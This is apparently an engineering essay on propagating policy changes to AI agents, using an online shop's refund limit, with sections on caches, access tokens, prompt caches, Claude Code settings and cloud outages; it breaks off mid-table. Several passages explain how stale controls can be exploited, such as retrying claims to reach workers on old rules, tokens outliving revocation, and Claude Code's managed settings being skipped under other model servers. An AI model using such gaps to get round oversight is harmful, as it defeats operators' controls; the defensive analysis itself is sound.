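Temporal can return a workflow to an earlier point in its history and move it to a corrected version in one operation. This resets the record of the task but doesn't undo its effects on outside systems. If the workflow paid a refund after that point, it could pay it again when it resumes, unless the payment service recognizes the duplicate.

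### What comes back after a restart

These decisions remain even after a full restart, because systems that handle long tasks save their state so that a restart won't destroy it. Suppose the shop stores each session in a database along with its policy version number, and staff restart all forty workers at 14:00:00. The workers load version 42, restore the 600 sessions, read the number 41 in each and fetch the old rules for them. At 14:30, 450 sessions still have the $500 limit, just as they would have without the restart.

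Products differ in what they keep after a restart. In NemoClaw, a related NVIDIA product, an operator can approve a blocked network destination while the agent is running. The approval isn't added to the saved policy and lasts only until the sandbox stops. In OpenAI's toolkit, an application can save a paused run and load it in a new process, which also restores any approval covering a tool for the rest of the run. OpenClaw keeps queued notifications through some restarts if it continues to use the same session store.

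Resuming a paused run can also bring back old code. For approvals that may take a long time, OpenAI advises developers to save their code's version number with the run and resume it with the matching code. This prevents errors, but if the developers wrote the refund limit into the code, the old limit comes back too. Keeping the limit in a separate policy lets the old code run under the new rule.

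The shop's worker processes should review restored work before they accept any requests. Unless staff have decided to let old sessions finish under version 41, the processes should move each session to the current version and drop any approval to use a tool for the rest of a run. They should also stop subagents whose main session has ended and check queued jobs as they start. The restored conversations may still mention the old limit.

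## Finding and clearing old copies of the rules

The $500 limit can remain in restored conversations, caches, access tokens and saved answers after every worker has loaded version 42. Restarting a process clears only the copies in that process's memory, so staff need to know where the others are and what removes each one.

### Making an inventory

Staff should list the copies before they need to change anything, because they will probably miss some if they have to search during a fraud.

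1. Start at the policy database and list every component that reads it. For each one, list what it stores afterwards and which other components read that. Continue until the list reaches the payment service.
2. Take one paid refund from the log and work backwards through everything that let it go through. This turns up copies that didn't come from the database, such as the agent's access token.
3. Search stored text for the old value. The limit may appear as "500", "five hundred dollars" or 50000 cents.
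4. For each copy, write down how to tell which policy version it reflects, how long it can last and what removes it.

If staff can't fill in step 4 for some copy, they should fix that one first. The table shows what the shop might find.

| Copy | What makes it stale | How staff can spot it | What clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled rules in memory | A missed reload, or a component with a private copy | An old version number in the worker's report, or a wrong decision despite the right number | A reload, or a restart for private copies |
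| Cached allow and deny decisions | A change to the rules or to the facts behind the decision | A repeated call gets the old answer, while a slightly different call gets the new one | Expiry, deletion or a new cache key |
| Cached moderation verdicts | A change to the filter's policy, model or threshold | Adding a space to the text changes the verdict | Expiry, deletion or a new cache key |
| Stored answers | A change to any rule that shaped the answer | A reply repeats an old one word for word, and the log shows no call to the model | A separate store for each policy version |
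| Access tokens | A withdrawn permission | A disabled account still gets through | Expiry or a revocation message |
| The conversation | A new prompt or limit | The agent keeps offering refunds on the old terms | A correction, or a new conversation |

### Compiled rules, decisions and verdicts

A policy engine often compiles rules so it can evaluate them quickly. The compiled copy is rarely out of date, because a worker compiles the rules again when it builds a complete new snapshot. A component that copied the limit into its own variable at startup is more dangerous, because it still uses $500 when the worker correctly reports that it has loaded version 42. Developers can look for such copies by searching the code for every place that reads the policy outside the main check.

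A cached decision answers one question, such as whether the agent may refund $300 on order 12346. The answer depends on the tool, the arguments, the state of the system and the policy, as in Agentao's formula. If the worker looks up cached decisions by tool and arguments alone, it can reuse an old answer after the state or the policy has changed. For example, if the shop also requires approval for a customer's third refund in a month, a cached decision to allow a refund could let the third one through without approval, even though the policy hasn't changed.

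The shop may not need to cache refund decisions, since comparing an amount with a limit takes almost no time. Caching makes more sense for moderation, where a filter model may need a second or more to check a text. If the filter produces a score, the shop should store the score instead of the verdict and compare it with the current threshold each time. For example, a text with a risk score of 0.6 passes when the threshold for blocking is 0.7. If staff lower the threshold to 0.5, the software will block the text at once without running the filter again. A new written policy or a retrained filter can change the scores, so after either change the filter has to score the text again.

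### Expiry, deletion and versioned keys

The simplest way to clear a cache is to give every entry an expiry time. This requires no messages and works even on copies that staff have forgotten. But until an entry expires, a worker may keep reusing an old approval. If every use restarts the expiry clock, a fraudster who resubmits the same text every 30 seconds can keep its old verdict in the cache indefinitely. For safety decisions, the clock should start when the software makes the decision and never restart.

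Pushed deletion is faster. Whatever changes the policy also sends the caches a request to delete the affected entries. *Scaling Memcache at Facebook* (Nishtala, Fugal and colleagues, 2013) describes the use of this method in a very large system. Facebook's web servers checked memcache, a shared in-memory store, before querying the database. After changing the database, a server sent memcache a request to delete the old value, rather than sending the new one. Deleting a value twice has the same result as deleting it once, so a server can safely repeat the request.

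But a deletion message can get lost, and an edit made directly in the database may not trigger one. Facebook sent deletions over TCP, which resends lost data, but sent reads over a faster protocol that doesn't. At peak load, its servers discarded 0.25% of reads, mostly because packets were late or missing. If the shop's deletion messages failed at that rate and each of the forty workers had its own cache, about one policy change in ten would leave an old entry in at least one cache.

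The third method is to include the policy version in the key, the label under which the cache stores an entry:

key = (policy version, tool, arguments, relevant state)

A worker using version 41 stores its approval of a refund under a key that begins with 41. After loading version 42, it looks for a key that begins with 42, finds nothing and checks the refund again. The old approval may still be in memory, but no worker using version 42 will look for it. The method doesn't rely on deletion messages, which can get lost. A worker that hasn't loaded version 42 will still use the old entries, so the method doesn't remove the delay in getting the new version to each worker. But each worker has to update only one number, however many entries its cache holds.

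The drawback is that every new version invalidates the whole cache, including decisions that the change didn't affect. Designers can reduce this waste by giving each decision a version number that covers only the rules behind it, so that a change to the network allowlist won't discard refund decisions. But if developers overlook a rule that a decision depends on, stale approvals will come back, so a version number for the whole policy is safer. The shop should also keep the 60-second expiry, because the facts about an order can change while the policy stays the same.

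### When a worker writes the old rule back

Clearing a cache at the wrong moment can fail even if the message to clear it arrives. Suppose the shop puts a shared cache in front of its policy database, and the cache stores the limit under the key "refund limit", without a version number.

| Time | Worker | Database | Shared cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:59:59.990 | Finds nothing in the cache and reads $500 from the database | $500 | Empty |
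| 14:00:00.000 | | Version 42 arrives, $100 | Empty |
| 14:00:00.005 | | $100 | Receives the deletion message and stays empty |
| 14:00:00.020 | Writes $500 to the cache | $100 | $500 |

The worker read the $500 limit before the change and wrote it to the cache after the deletion. Other workers will get $500 from the cache until the entry expires or staff change the limit again. Nishtala and colleagues call this a stale set.

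Facebook prevented it with leases. When a server requests a value that isn't in the cache, the cache gives it a 64-bit number that is valid only for that key. The server has to present the number when it writes the value. A deletion cancels any number already issued for that key, so in the example the cache would reject the worker's $500. The next worker to request the limit would get a new number, read $100 from the database and store it. The first worker would still have $500 in its own memory, so it should treat the rejection as a sign that the limit has changed and read it again before deciding anything.

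Leases also help when many servers need the same missing value at once. Facebook's caches gave out only one lease per key every ten seconds and made the other servers wait briefly before trying again. By then the first server had usually stored the value. For a set of keys especially prone to these surges, leases reduced the peak load on the database from 17,000 queries a second to 1,300. The shop could use the same technique if a new policy version causes all its workers to query the database at once.

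A version check is another way to prevent the race. Here each deletion carries the number of the new policy version, and the cache remembers it:

```
on delete(key, version):
    remove the value
    minimum[key] = max(minimum[key], version)

on write(key, value, version):
    if version < minimum[key]: refuse
    store the value
    minimum[key] = version
```

A deletion leaves no stored value, so comparing the new value's version with the stored value's wouldn't be enough. The worker also has to read the limit and its version number in a single query, or it may label the old limit as version 42.

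Both defences fail if the deletion message never arrives, because the lease stays valid and the minimum stays at 41. If the key includes the version, the late write doesn't affect workers that have loaded version 42, because it stores $500 under version 41, which they never read.

Facebook's caches kept deleted values for a short time and could return them, marked as stale, so that an application could proceed without waiting for current data. Nishtala and colleagues report that most applications could use these values without any changes. That is reasonable for a social network, where a slightly outdated page rarely matters. The shop should not use an old refund limit when staff have just lowered it because of fraud, but it could do so after they raise the limit.

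### Access tokens as cached decisions

When an agent signs in to a service, an identity provider checks its account and issues an access token, a signed credential that specifies what the holder may do and when the token expires. Many services check the signature and expiry time themselves, without contacting the identity provider again. The token is therefore a cached decision, and it can still work after the permission has been withdrawn. Tokens from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, normally last an hour. According to Microsoft, this meant that Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects, could take up to an hour to react to a deleted account.

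Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found that they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk. It now also uses continuous access evaluation (CAE), a form of pushed deletion in which Entra sends services updates about important account changes. Microsoft's stated delays vary widely.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| The user leaves the permitted range of network addresses | None |
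| An administrator disables the account or revokes its sessions, or the password changes | Near real time as a goal, but up to 15 minutes |
| An administrator changes an access policy or a group's members | Up to one day, or two hours for some policy updates |
| An administrator re-enables an account just after disabling it | Typically 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams, 35 to 40 for Exchange |

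Suppose the shop's agent uses an ordinary user account that belongs to a group called "refund issuers". Removing the account from the group may take a day to have an effect, while disabling the account may take only minutes. Microsoft advises staff who need a group or policy change to apply immediately to revoke the user's sessions as well. The agent's software may also have cached the token. When a service rejects a token early, it sends a claim challenge, which is a signal to ignore the cached copy and request a new token. Older software may need an update to handle this signal.

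Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) reports independent tests of four Microsoft services. SharePoint and Teams usually stopped accepting a token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. The testers ran each combination of service and event only three times, so these figures are rough, but they are well within Microsoft's 15 minutes.

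Coverage was a bigger problem than speed. Of 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens the testers could inspect, only 33 supported CAE. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys, showed no sign of supporting it. The software requesting a token also chooses whether to ask for CAE, so a thief with the right stolen credential can request a token without it. According to Insinuator, such a token can work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account. If the shop relied on disabling the agent's account to stop three fraudulent $400 claims a minute, a 90-minute delay would cost it $108,000.

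CAE tokens can last up to 28 hours because Microsoft relies on revocation messages instead of early expiry. Microsoft maintains that this doesn't weaken security, but Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. The argument for them depends on Entra sending a message for every change that matters. Microsoft's list of events that trigger a message doesn't include removing a role, and Insinuator didn't test that case. Only seven of the 33 resources in Insinuator's sample issued the longer tokens. Administrators can restore the usual lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

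The shop has more control over tokens it issues itself. It can write the policy version into each one, and the payment service can reject any token whose version is below its minimum, just as it rejects old approvals.

### Prompt caches and answer caches

Systems built on language models use two kinds of cache that are easy to confuse. A prompt cache saves some of the model's calculations, so the model doesn't have to process the same opening text again. An answer cache saves finished replies and reuses them for similar questions.

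According to OpenAI, its prompt cache stores the numbers that the model calculates while reading a prompt, not the text itself. A later request can reuse them only if its opening text matches exactly. The model then reads the rest of the request and generates a new reply. If staff change "$500" to "$100" in the system prompt, the saved calculations no longer match from that point on, so the model processes the new text and the old entry cannot restore the old limit. OpenAI provides no way to clear the cache by hand, but staff don't need to clear it for a policy change.

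Changing a rule in an open session means paying to cache the text after it again. Anthropic explains that its cache covers the tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the messages, and that a change to one part invalidates that part and everything after it. Suppose each of the shop's 600 open sessions has 20,000 tokens of conversation after the changed sentence, or 12 million tokens in total (here a token is a short piece of text, not a credential). Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price for Claude Opus 5.5 of $5 per million tokens to store text in the cache for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back. An ordinary round of messages would therefore cost $2.40, while updating every session would cost about $60 once, which is less than the cost of one fraudulent refund.

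An answer cache is a risk because it can return an old reply without sending the new question to the model. Suppose a customer asked last week, "Can I get $300 back for a broken lamp today?", and the agent replied that it could pay immediately. Another customer now asks about a broken chair. The software classifies the questions as similar and returns the old reply, even though version 42 requires approval. Changing the system prompt has no effect because the software doesn't call the model. A stricter output filter won't help either if it checks only new replies.

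Searching the stored answers for "$500" would miss this one, which never mentions the limit. The shop should keep a separate store for each version of the policy and system prompt, and search only the current one. Answers about opening hours can go in another store that refund changes don't affect. Running stored answers through the current output filter is also sensible, but a filter that looks for abusive text may not detect an outdated promise.

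### Old instructions in the conversation

Prompt caching gives developers a reason to keep sending an old prompt, though the cache itself can't bring one back. Changing the start of a long conversation makes the next reply slower and more expensive, so some software avoids changing it. Claude Code reads a project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, when a session starts and keeps it in memory. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* states that an edit takes effect only after the user clears the conversation, compacts it (replaces it with a summary) or restarts the program. By default, a resumed conversation also keeps its original system prompt until the next compaction, even if the program has been restarted.

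Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes an event called InstructionsLoaded, which can run a hook whenever Claude Code loads an instruction file. The event gives one of five reasons for the load:

| Load reason | What happened |
|---|---|
| session_start | A session started |
| nested_traversal | Claude opened a folder that has its own instruction file |
| path_glob_match | Claude used a file whose path matches a conditional rule |
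| include | Another instruction file imported this one |
| compact | Claude Code reloaded its instructions after compaction |

Editing the file is not one of the five reasons. If someone edits a folder's instructions before Claude first opens that folder, Claude gets the new text. Once Claude has opened the folder, the old text is part of the conversation, and editing the file doesn't change it.

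An organization can use the event to log each time a file loads, then compare those times with the time of the edit to find sessions with old instructions. The hook can't stop a file from loading. Claude Code gives the hook the file's path but not its contents, so the hook should also record a hash of the file. The hash might not match what was loaded, because the hook runs in the background and someone could edit the file before the hook reads it.

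A permission rule is better than an instruction file for an urgent prohibition. If a user adds a rule that denies an entire tool, Claude can't call that tool from the next request onward, even if the user adds the rule mid-turn.

Developers can also put new instructions at the end of the conversation, where they don't disturb the cache. Claude Code has done this with output styles since version 2.1.251, so a new style takes effect with the user's next message. OpenAI's models from GPT-6.2 onward similarly place a request's top-level instructions after the conversation. Developers can change these instructions every turn but pay full price for them each time. By contrast, a developer message at the start of the conversation stays in its history, so a refund limit that changes often belongs in the top-level instructions.

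Adding the new limit doesn't remove the old one. The conversation may still contain "refunds up to $500 need no approval" and the agent's own promise to pay $300 immediately, and the model may follow either. A summary can make the old rule harder to detect by restating it as a fact, in different words and without a version number. Hooks can also bring back old text. According to Anthropic, when a user resumes a session, Claude Code replays the text that hooks added in earlier turns without rerunning those hooks. It does rerun session-start hooks, so those are a better place for rules that may change.

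The most thorough remedy is to start a new conversation and give the agent only the facts it needs from the database, such as the order and the amount. The agent may then lose something the customer said earlier. Deleting selected parts of the old conversation preserves more, but a mistake in the deletion code can be hard to notice.

Anthropic described such a mistake in a postmortem on Claude Code. On March 26, 2026, it released a change that was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Those sessions would have missed the prompt cache anyway, and the change was meant to make resuming them cheaper (InfoQ, 2026). Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working but seemed forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The bug affected the model's reasoning,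 not a safety rule, but the shop could easily make the same error when removing old limits from 600 sessions. Its software should record in each session that it has cleared the text for version 42, and check that record before deleting anything else.

The shop can avoid much of this work by leaving the refund limit out of the prompt. Instead, it can use the prompt to instruct the agent to submit every refund request to the enforcement point and promise nothing until it gets an answer. The prompt will then still be correct when the limit changes.

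## Getting a change to every machine

Staff save version 42 of the rules once, but forty workers have to load it. Until they all have, whether a $300 refund needs approval depends on which worker handles it. Organizations that keep their rules on thousands of laptops, or in data centres around the world, have the same problem on a larger scale.

### How long the old limit lasts

The worst case for the shop begins with a worker that polls the table just before 14:00:00. It polls again at 14:00:30, finds version 42 and finishes loading it at 14:00:32. Just before then, it approves a $300 refund under version 41 and caches the decision. The payment fails, and the customer asks for the same refund again. If the cache key contains no version number and nothing clears the cache, the worker can reuse the approval until 14:01:32. The money moves 20 seconds later, at 14:01:52:

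30 + 2 + 60 + 20 = 112 seconds

Two of the changes described earlier shorten this.

| Design | Calculation | Latest payment under the old limit |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 + 2 + 60 + 20 | 112 seconds after the change |
| Policy version in the cache key | 30 + 2 + 20 | 52 seconds |
| The same, plus a second check in the worker just before payment | 30 + 2 | 32 seconds |

The second check in the bottom row uses only the worker's own snapshot. Reading the current version number from the database or setting a minimum version at the payment service, both described earlier, would shorten the delay further.

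The table assumes that every poll succeeds. Each failed poll adds 30 seconds to the delay, and a worker that loses its connection to the database can keep version 41 indefinitely. The shop can prevent this by having each worker stop paying refunds 90 seconds after its last successful poll. Every worker then stops using the old limit within about 90 seconds, even if the network fails, but a longer database failure stops all refunds.

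A typical change is a little faster than the worst case. If the workers poll at random moments, each finds version 42 after an average of 15 seconds. For n workers and a polling interval P, the last one can be expected to find it after:

P × n/(n + 1) = 30 × 40/41 ≈ 29.3 seconds

With 4,000 workers the delay would still be just under 30 seconds, so it depends almost entirely on the polling interval. Polling every five seconds would cut the delay to 4.9 seconds and raise the database load from 1.3 queries a second to eight, which is still very little.

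Suppose that in a busy hour, two refunds a second fall in the range that version 42 affects, above $100 and up to $500. A worker takes on average 15 seconds to find the new version and 2 to load it, so the workers decide about 2 × 17 = 34 refunds under the old limit after the change, not counting cached decisions. At 14:00:00, another 2 × 20 = 40 refunds have already passed the check and are waiting for payment. Those 40 are more than half of the total, and a second check can stop them even though faster polling can't.

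A fraudster can also exploit the difference between workers. Suppose half the workers have switched to the new limit, and each request goes to a worker chosen at random. Someone who submits the same $300 claim three times has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of reaching at least one worker that still uses the old limit.

The control path can shorten the usual delay by sending every worker a message as soon as it stores a new version. Messages can get lost, so the workers should keep polling, and the worst-case delay stays the same.

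### Claude Code's managed settings

In Claude Code, a widely used product, an organization can impose managed settings on all its developers. Anthropic documents several ways to deliver these settings, each with its own schedule, so how long a change takes to arrive depends on the method.

| Where the organization puts the settings | When Claude Code reads them |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's servers | At startup, then every hour |
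| The device's own policy store, such as the Windows registry | At startup, then every 30 minutes |
| A settings file on the device | At startup, then whenever the file changes |

The last two rows leave out the time the organization's own tools need to put the policy on each device. Hourly polling is slow, but it puts less load on the servers. If 100,000 copies of the program polled every 30 seconds, the servers would receive about 3,300 requests a second, compared with 28 for hourly polling.

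By default, Claude Code takes its policy from the highest-ranked source that has one and ignores most settings in the others. Anthropic's servers rank first, so if an organization already uses them, a deny rule that an administrator adds to the device's policy store to save time has no effect. Claude Code gives no warning, although its status command lists the sources it skipped. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can have it merge the sources instead, but they have to set this up in advance.

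Restarting the program doesn't guarantee a newer policy either. Anthropic explains that on a machine that has fetched settings before, Claude Code applies its stored copy at startup and fetches fresh settings in the background. If an administrator forbids a command and asks all developers to restart, a developer whose connection to the server fails will get the old rules again, with a warning that the cached policy is in effect.

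A machine that has never fetched the settings has no stored copy. If the developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the settings before opening the session. If they take longer, or if the program starts without a sign-in, the session opens without them and the restrictions take effect a little later. If the fetch fails, the session runs without the server's settings, although any policy on the device still applies. A build machine that starts from a clean disk every time could lack a stored copy at every launch.

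The option to refuse to start without a fresh fetch closes both gaps but can cause the lockout described earlier. The option is itself a setting that has to reach each machine. Once it arrives from the server, Claude Code stores it and applies it at later startups. To protect the first launch, an administrator has to put it on the device beforehand. The option also covers only startup. If an hourly poll fails later, the session keeps its current settings. Even when the poll succeeds, a few changes, such as a different choice of model, don't take effect until the next launch.

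Claude Code doesn't fetch the policy if a developer has set the program to use another company's servers for the model, so some copies never receive it. Anthropic therefore describes these settings as a client-side control, not a security boundary.

The shop's workers should read the policy from the database when they start, and pay no refunds until they have. If the shop keeps a copy on disk in case the database fails, a restarted worker should measure the copy's age from the last successful poll and apply the same 90-second limit.

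### When machines receive changes in different orders

A rule that arrives late does more harm if people have already acted as if it were in force. Google designed its authorization system, Zanzibar, around this problem. Services such as Drive and YouTube use Zanzibar to check whether a user may see an object. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system then held more than two trillion permissions, copied to more than 30 locations.

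Pang and colleagues call the danger the "new enemy" problem. In one of their examples, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document and then asks Charlie to add new text. A server with an old copy of the list would show Bob the new text. In the other example, Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then moves new documents into it. The documents take their permissions from the folder, so a server that applies the second change without the first lets Bob read them. Bob could already read the old contents, so a short delay in blocking his access to those does little harm, but Alice wanted to keep the new contents from him.

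Zanzibar's database gives every change a timestamp, and if one change leads to another, the later one always gets the later timestamp. Zanzibar evaluates each check at a single timestamp, so a check that includes the second change also includes the first, which solves the folder case. For the document, Zanzibar issues a token, called a zookie, containing the current timestamp when Charlie saves the new text. The application stores the token with the text and sends it whenever someone asks to read the text. Zanzibar then has to use permissions at least as recent as the token's timestamp.

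With tokens, a Zanzibar server can use its local copy of the permissions whenever that copy is recent enough. Looking up the latest permissions every time would require slow exchanges between distant data centres. Zanzibar could answer most requests with tokens more than ten seconds old locally, and these requests were about a hundred times as common as those with newer tokens.

The shop can use the same idea. Suppose that at 14:05, staff give 5,000 customers the right to claim $300 for late deliveries, expecting to approve each claim by hand as version 42 requires. A worker that had missed version 42 would pay the claims automatically. If staff store "at least version 42" with each right, the worker has to load version 42 or later before it can decide. Workers can also write the version number on an order whenever they send a refund to staff, so that a fraudster who resubmits the claim gets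 the same answer from every worker. Raising the minimum version at the payment service applies the requirement to all refunds at once, but it also forces workers to recheck refunds unrelated to the change.

Zanzibar treats its rules about permissions, such as the rule that anyone who can edit a document can also view it, differently from the permissions themselves. Each server loads these rules independently, and a monitoring job finds the timestamps available on every server in the cluster. All the servers working on a request then use the same one of these timestamps, so the one-version guarantee holds across the cluster even if some servers can no longer reach the store that holds the rules. This also means that a server that stops receiving new rules would hold the others back. In the shop, one stuck worker would keep the other thirty-nine on version 41, so during a fraud, staff should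 take that worker out of service rather than wait for it.

### An old version that arrives late

In October 2025 an outdated configuration overwrote a newer one at Amazon and caused a long outage, even though the software checked for this mistake. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how. Many other services depend on DynamoDB, a database service that programs find through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A component called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that assigns addresses to DynamoDB's names, and three independent Enactors in different locations put the plans into effect.

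Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through the list of names, one at a time. On October 19, the following happened:

1. One Enactor passed its check, started on a plan and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
3. The second Enactor began deleting plans much older than its own.
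4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check had succeeded long before and no longer meant anything.
5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the name lost all its addresses.

Because the plan was missing, no Enactor could apply another update either, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Starting at 11:48 p.m., programs in the region couldn't make new connections to DynamoDB through that name. Engineers restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as their cached copies expired. Related problems in other services lasted until the afternoon.

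Each Enactor replaced the addresses for a name in a single transaction, so nobody saw a partly applied plan, but an atomic write can still install an out-of-date plan. To prevent that, each destination has to compare versions as part of the write. The shop's workers already do this while holding their load locks. Even if a separate program sent out the policies, every worker that had version 42 would reject a late copy of version 41, however long ago that program made its own check.

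The clean-up made matters worse because it judged plans by age. The shop should delete a version only when no worker is using it and no sender is still waiting to send it. If a worker's version disappears anyway, the worker can keep the valid copy in its memory until someone resolves the problem. After the outage, AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It planned to fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them on again.

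### A policy change that reached the whole world in seconds

Fast delivery can also be dangerous, as it was for Google on June 12, 2025. Google's full report, which a customer reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), concerns Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within its quota. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a regional database.

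On May 29, Google added code to Service Control for a new kind of quota check. The code was released region by region without problems, because it would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Such a change came two weeks later with some fields left blank by mistake, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. The new code failed to handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

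Google had released the code gradually but sent the data that triggered it to all regions at once. A gradual release reveals faults only in code that runs. If Google had first applied the policy change in one region, it would probably have found the fault there.

Google had built a switch, or "red button", to turn off the new check. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 and had applied it everywhere within 40. Most regions then recovered, but in the largest ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Full recovery in the us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google (2025) lists the interface to its Gemini models among the affected services, so customers' agents could lose their models as well as their tools. The outage also took down Google's status page, and Google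 published its first notice about an hour after the crashes began.

The usual defence against such an overload is randomized exponential backoff, which Service Control lacked. After each failed attempt, a program waits for a random time before retrying, for example up to one second, then up to two, then up to four, so that the programs don't all retry at once. The shop's workers need the same precaution if staff restart all forty together, or if a raised minimum at the payment service makes them all reload at once.

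According to Ventrata's copy of the report, Google committed to rolling out globally copied data in steps, with time to detect problems, even when the business wants the data everywhere almost immediately. It also froze manual policy changes until it could repair the system. Such a freeze is reasonable for quotas, but a company under attack would need an exception for lowering limits.

### What a staged rollout costs

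In a staged rollout, a few machines get the new version first, and the others follow if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the shop gives version 42 to one worker for five minutes, then to four workers for another five, and then to all forty. If version 42 blocks every refund it handles and the staff notice within the first five minutes, the fault stops only one fortieth of the shop's refunds during that time.

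Meanwhile the other workers keep the old limit. At the earlier rate of three fraudulent $400 claims a minute, the shop is losing $1,200 a minute, so the two stages cost:

(39/40 × 5 + 36/40 × 5) × $1,200 = $11,250

If p is the chance that version 42 has a serious fault, and L is the loss that staging would prevent in that case, the delay is worthwhile only if p × L is more than $11,250. With a 2% chance of a fault, L would have to exceed $562,500. The shop is unlikely to lose that much from a few minutes without refunds, so it should send the lower limit to every worker quickly. When a change raises the limit, waiting ten minutes takes only some staff time on approvals, so staging is almost always worth it.

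Staff should divide the traffic by customer instead of by worker. If only one worker has version 42, a customer who retries will probably reach a different worker and get a different answer. Each worker can load both versions and use the new one for a fixed share of customers. The payment service's minimum version has to stay at 41 until the last stage.

Some products can't roll out a change in stages. Anthropic's console, for example, sends settings to everyone in the organization because it can't yet target a group. An administrator who wants to try a Claude Code rule on ten developers first has to use another route, such as a settings file on those developers' machines. Anthropic recommends checking one machine before the rest.

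### Shadow mode and one agent at a time

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber stages the rules for the filters that guard its customer-facing agents. A small language model reads each user message and each agent reply, along with lists of what that agent should and shouldn't deal with, and allows or blocks the text. The same model serves many agents, but each agent has its own lists. The filter doesn't examine tool calls the agent makes between the message and the reply.

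To change an agent's lists, Uber's staff edit a copy of the current policy, leaving the active policy unchanged. The edited copy, called the candidate, then has to meet set thresholds on clear everyday cases, on attacks and on a sample of real traffic. Staff keep the examples that prompted the change out of these tests, because a candidate written to fix certain errors will do well on them. After a person has reviewed the candidate, it runs in shadow mode on a sample of live messages. It then makes real decisions for a limited share of traffic, and later for all traffic. The same snapshot of the policy goes through every stage. If a stage fails, the previous snapshot stays in force or staff restore it.

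The lists are configuration, separate from the software that runs the model, so Uber can promote one agent's policy without redeploying anything the other agents use. A mistake in one agent's list should affect only that agent.

In shadow mode, staff look at the messages on which the new and old policies disagree. Pal and colleagues warn against counting these disagreements as errors, since the old policy may be the one that is wrong, so people have to judge them independently. A shadow run can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one message in 10,000 and the run covers 5,000, there is about a 61% chance that it won't appear. And the run includes only conversations that the old policy allowed to continue, so it can't show how customers would react to being blocked.

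Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the filter wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows less than 2% of those it should block. They don't report how many bad candidates the shadow stage caught or how long a rollout takes, so these figures are evidence for the filter more than for Uber's release process. They also tested several kinds of lists on 2,000 messages from a test set they built.

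| What the filter model received | Messages it should have blocked but allowed | Legitimate messages it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| A list of permitted topics | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden topics only | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Lists of both kinds | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The revision in the third row was based on the errors in the second, which makes the result look better than it should. When the researchers repeated the exercise with separate messages for each version, the share wrongly allowed still fell, from 11.5% to 5.1% and then to 2.7%. The third version blocked slightly more legitimate messages than the second, 3.9% compared with 2.7%, so a revision that reduces one kind of error can increase another.

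### Tighten fast, loosen slowly

The calculations for the shop support the common rule of tightening fast and loosening slowly. Uber's system partly follows this rule. An agent's own lists go through all the stages, but an entry that staff add to the central list of known attacks takes effect for every agent. The bottom row of the table suggests a drawback this can have. Compared with the revised list of permitted topics alone, using both lists cut the share of bad messages that got through by more than half, but more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked. For a company that receives 10,000 legitimate messages a day, that would mean blocking about 460 more of them.

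In the Google outage, blank fields crashed the program, and they would have done so whether the rule tightened or loosened the quotas. Staff can tell from the direction of a change what happens if it arrives late, but not whether the software can read it. They therefore need to release a change in stages if it uses a new field or a new kind of rule, even if it only tightens the policy. Lowering a number that they have lowered many times before is much safer to send everywhere at once.

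Google's fix also went against the rule, because the red button removed a check from every region as fast as engineers could manage. When a faulty restriction has stopped everything, loosening it slowly prolongs the outage. Google also plans to let requests through in future if a check of this kind fails. For quotas, the worst result is that some customers use more than their share for a while. The shop can't let refunds exceed their limit during a fraud, so its own red button should restore rules that have worked before on the workers, or switch off the refund tool.

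Automatic restrictions may also need a limit on how quickly they spread. During the October outage at Amazon, faulty health checks repeatedly took working machines out of service. AWS then planned to cap how much capacity one load balancer, which divides traffic among machines, can remove in this way. If the shop lets a fraud detector switch off refunds for suspicious customers, it could require a person's approval once the detector has blocked more than, say, 5% of customers in an hour.

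The shop can do all this by having two routes for changes. The emergency route allows only a few prepared actions, such as lowering the limit, switching off the refund tool and raising the payment service's minimum version. Staff practise them regularly. Even on this route, one worker loads the new version first and decides a few test refunds before the others follow. This test would catch a version that crashes the software, and if it takes ten seconds, the delay costs less than $200 at the earlier rate of fraud. All other changes go through the stages.

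A second person should review an emergency change within the hour. A reminder is a safer way to make sure nobody forgets the change than an expiry time, which would raise the limit again automatically, possibly while the fraud was still going on.

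## Edits made directly in the database or file

At 14:20 in the refund example, an engineer edits the policy database directly, raising the limit from $100 to $1,000 but leaving the version number at 42.

### What the edit skips

The shop's control path does several jobs for each approved change, and the engineer's edit gets none of them.

| What the control path does | What can happen without it |
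|---|---|
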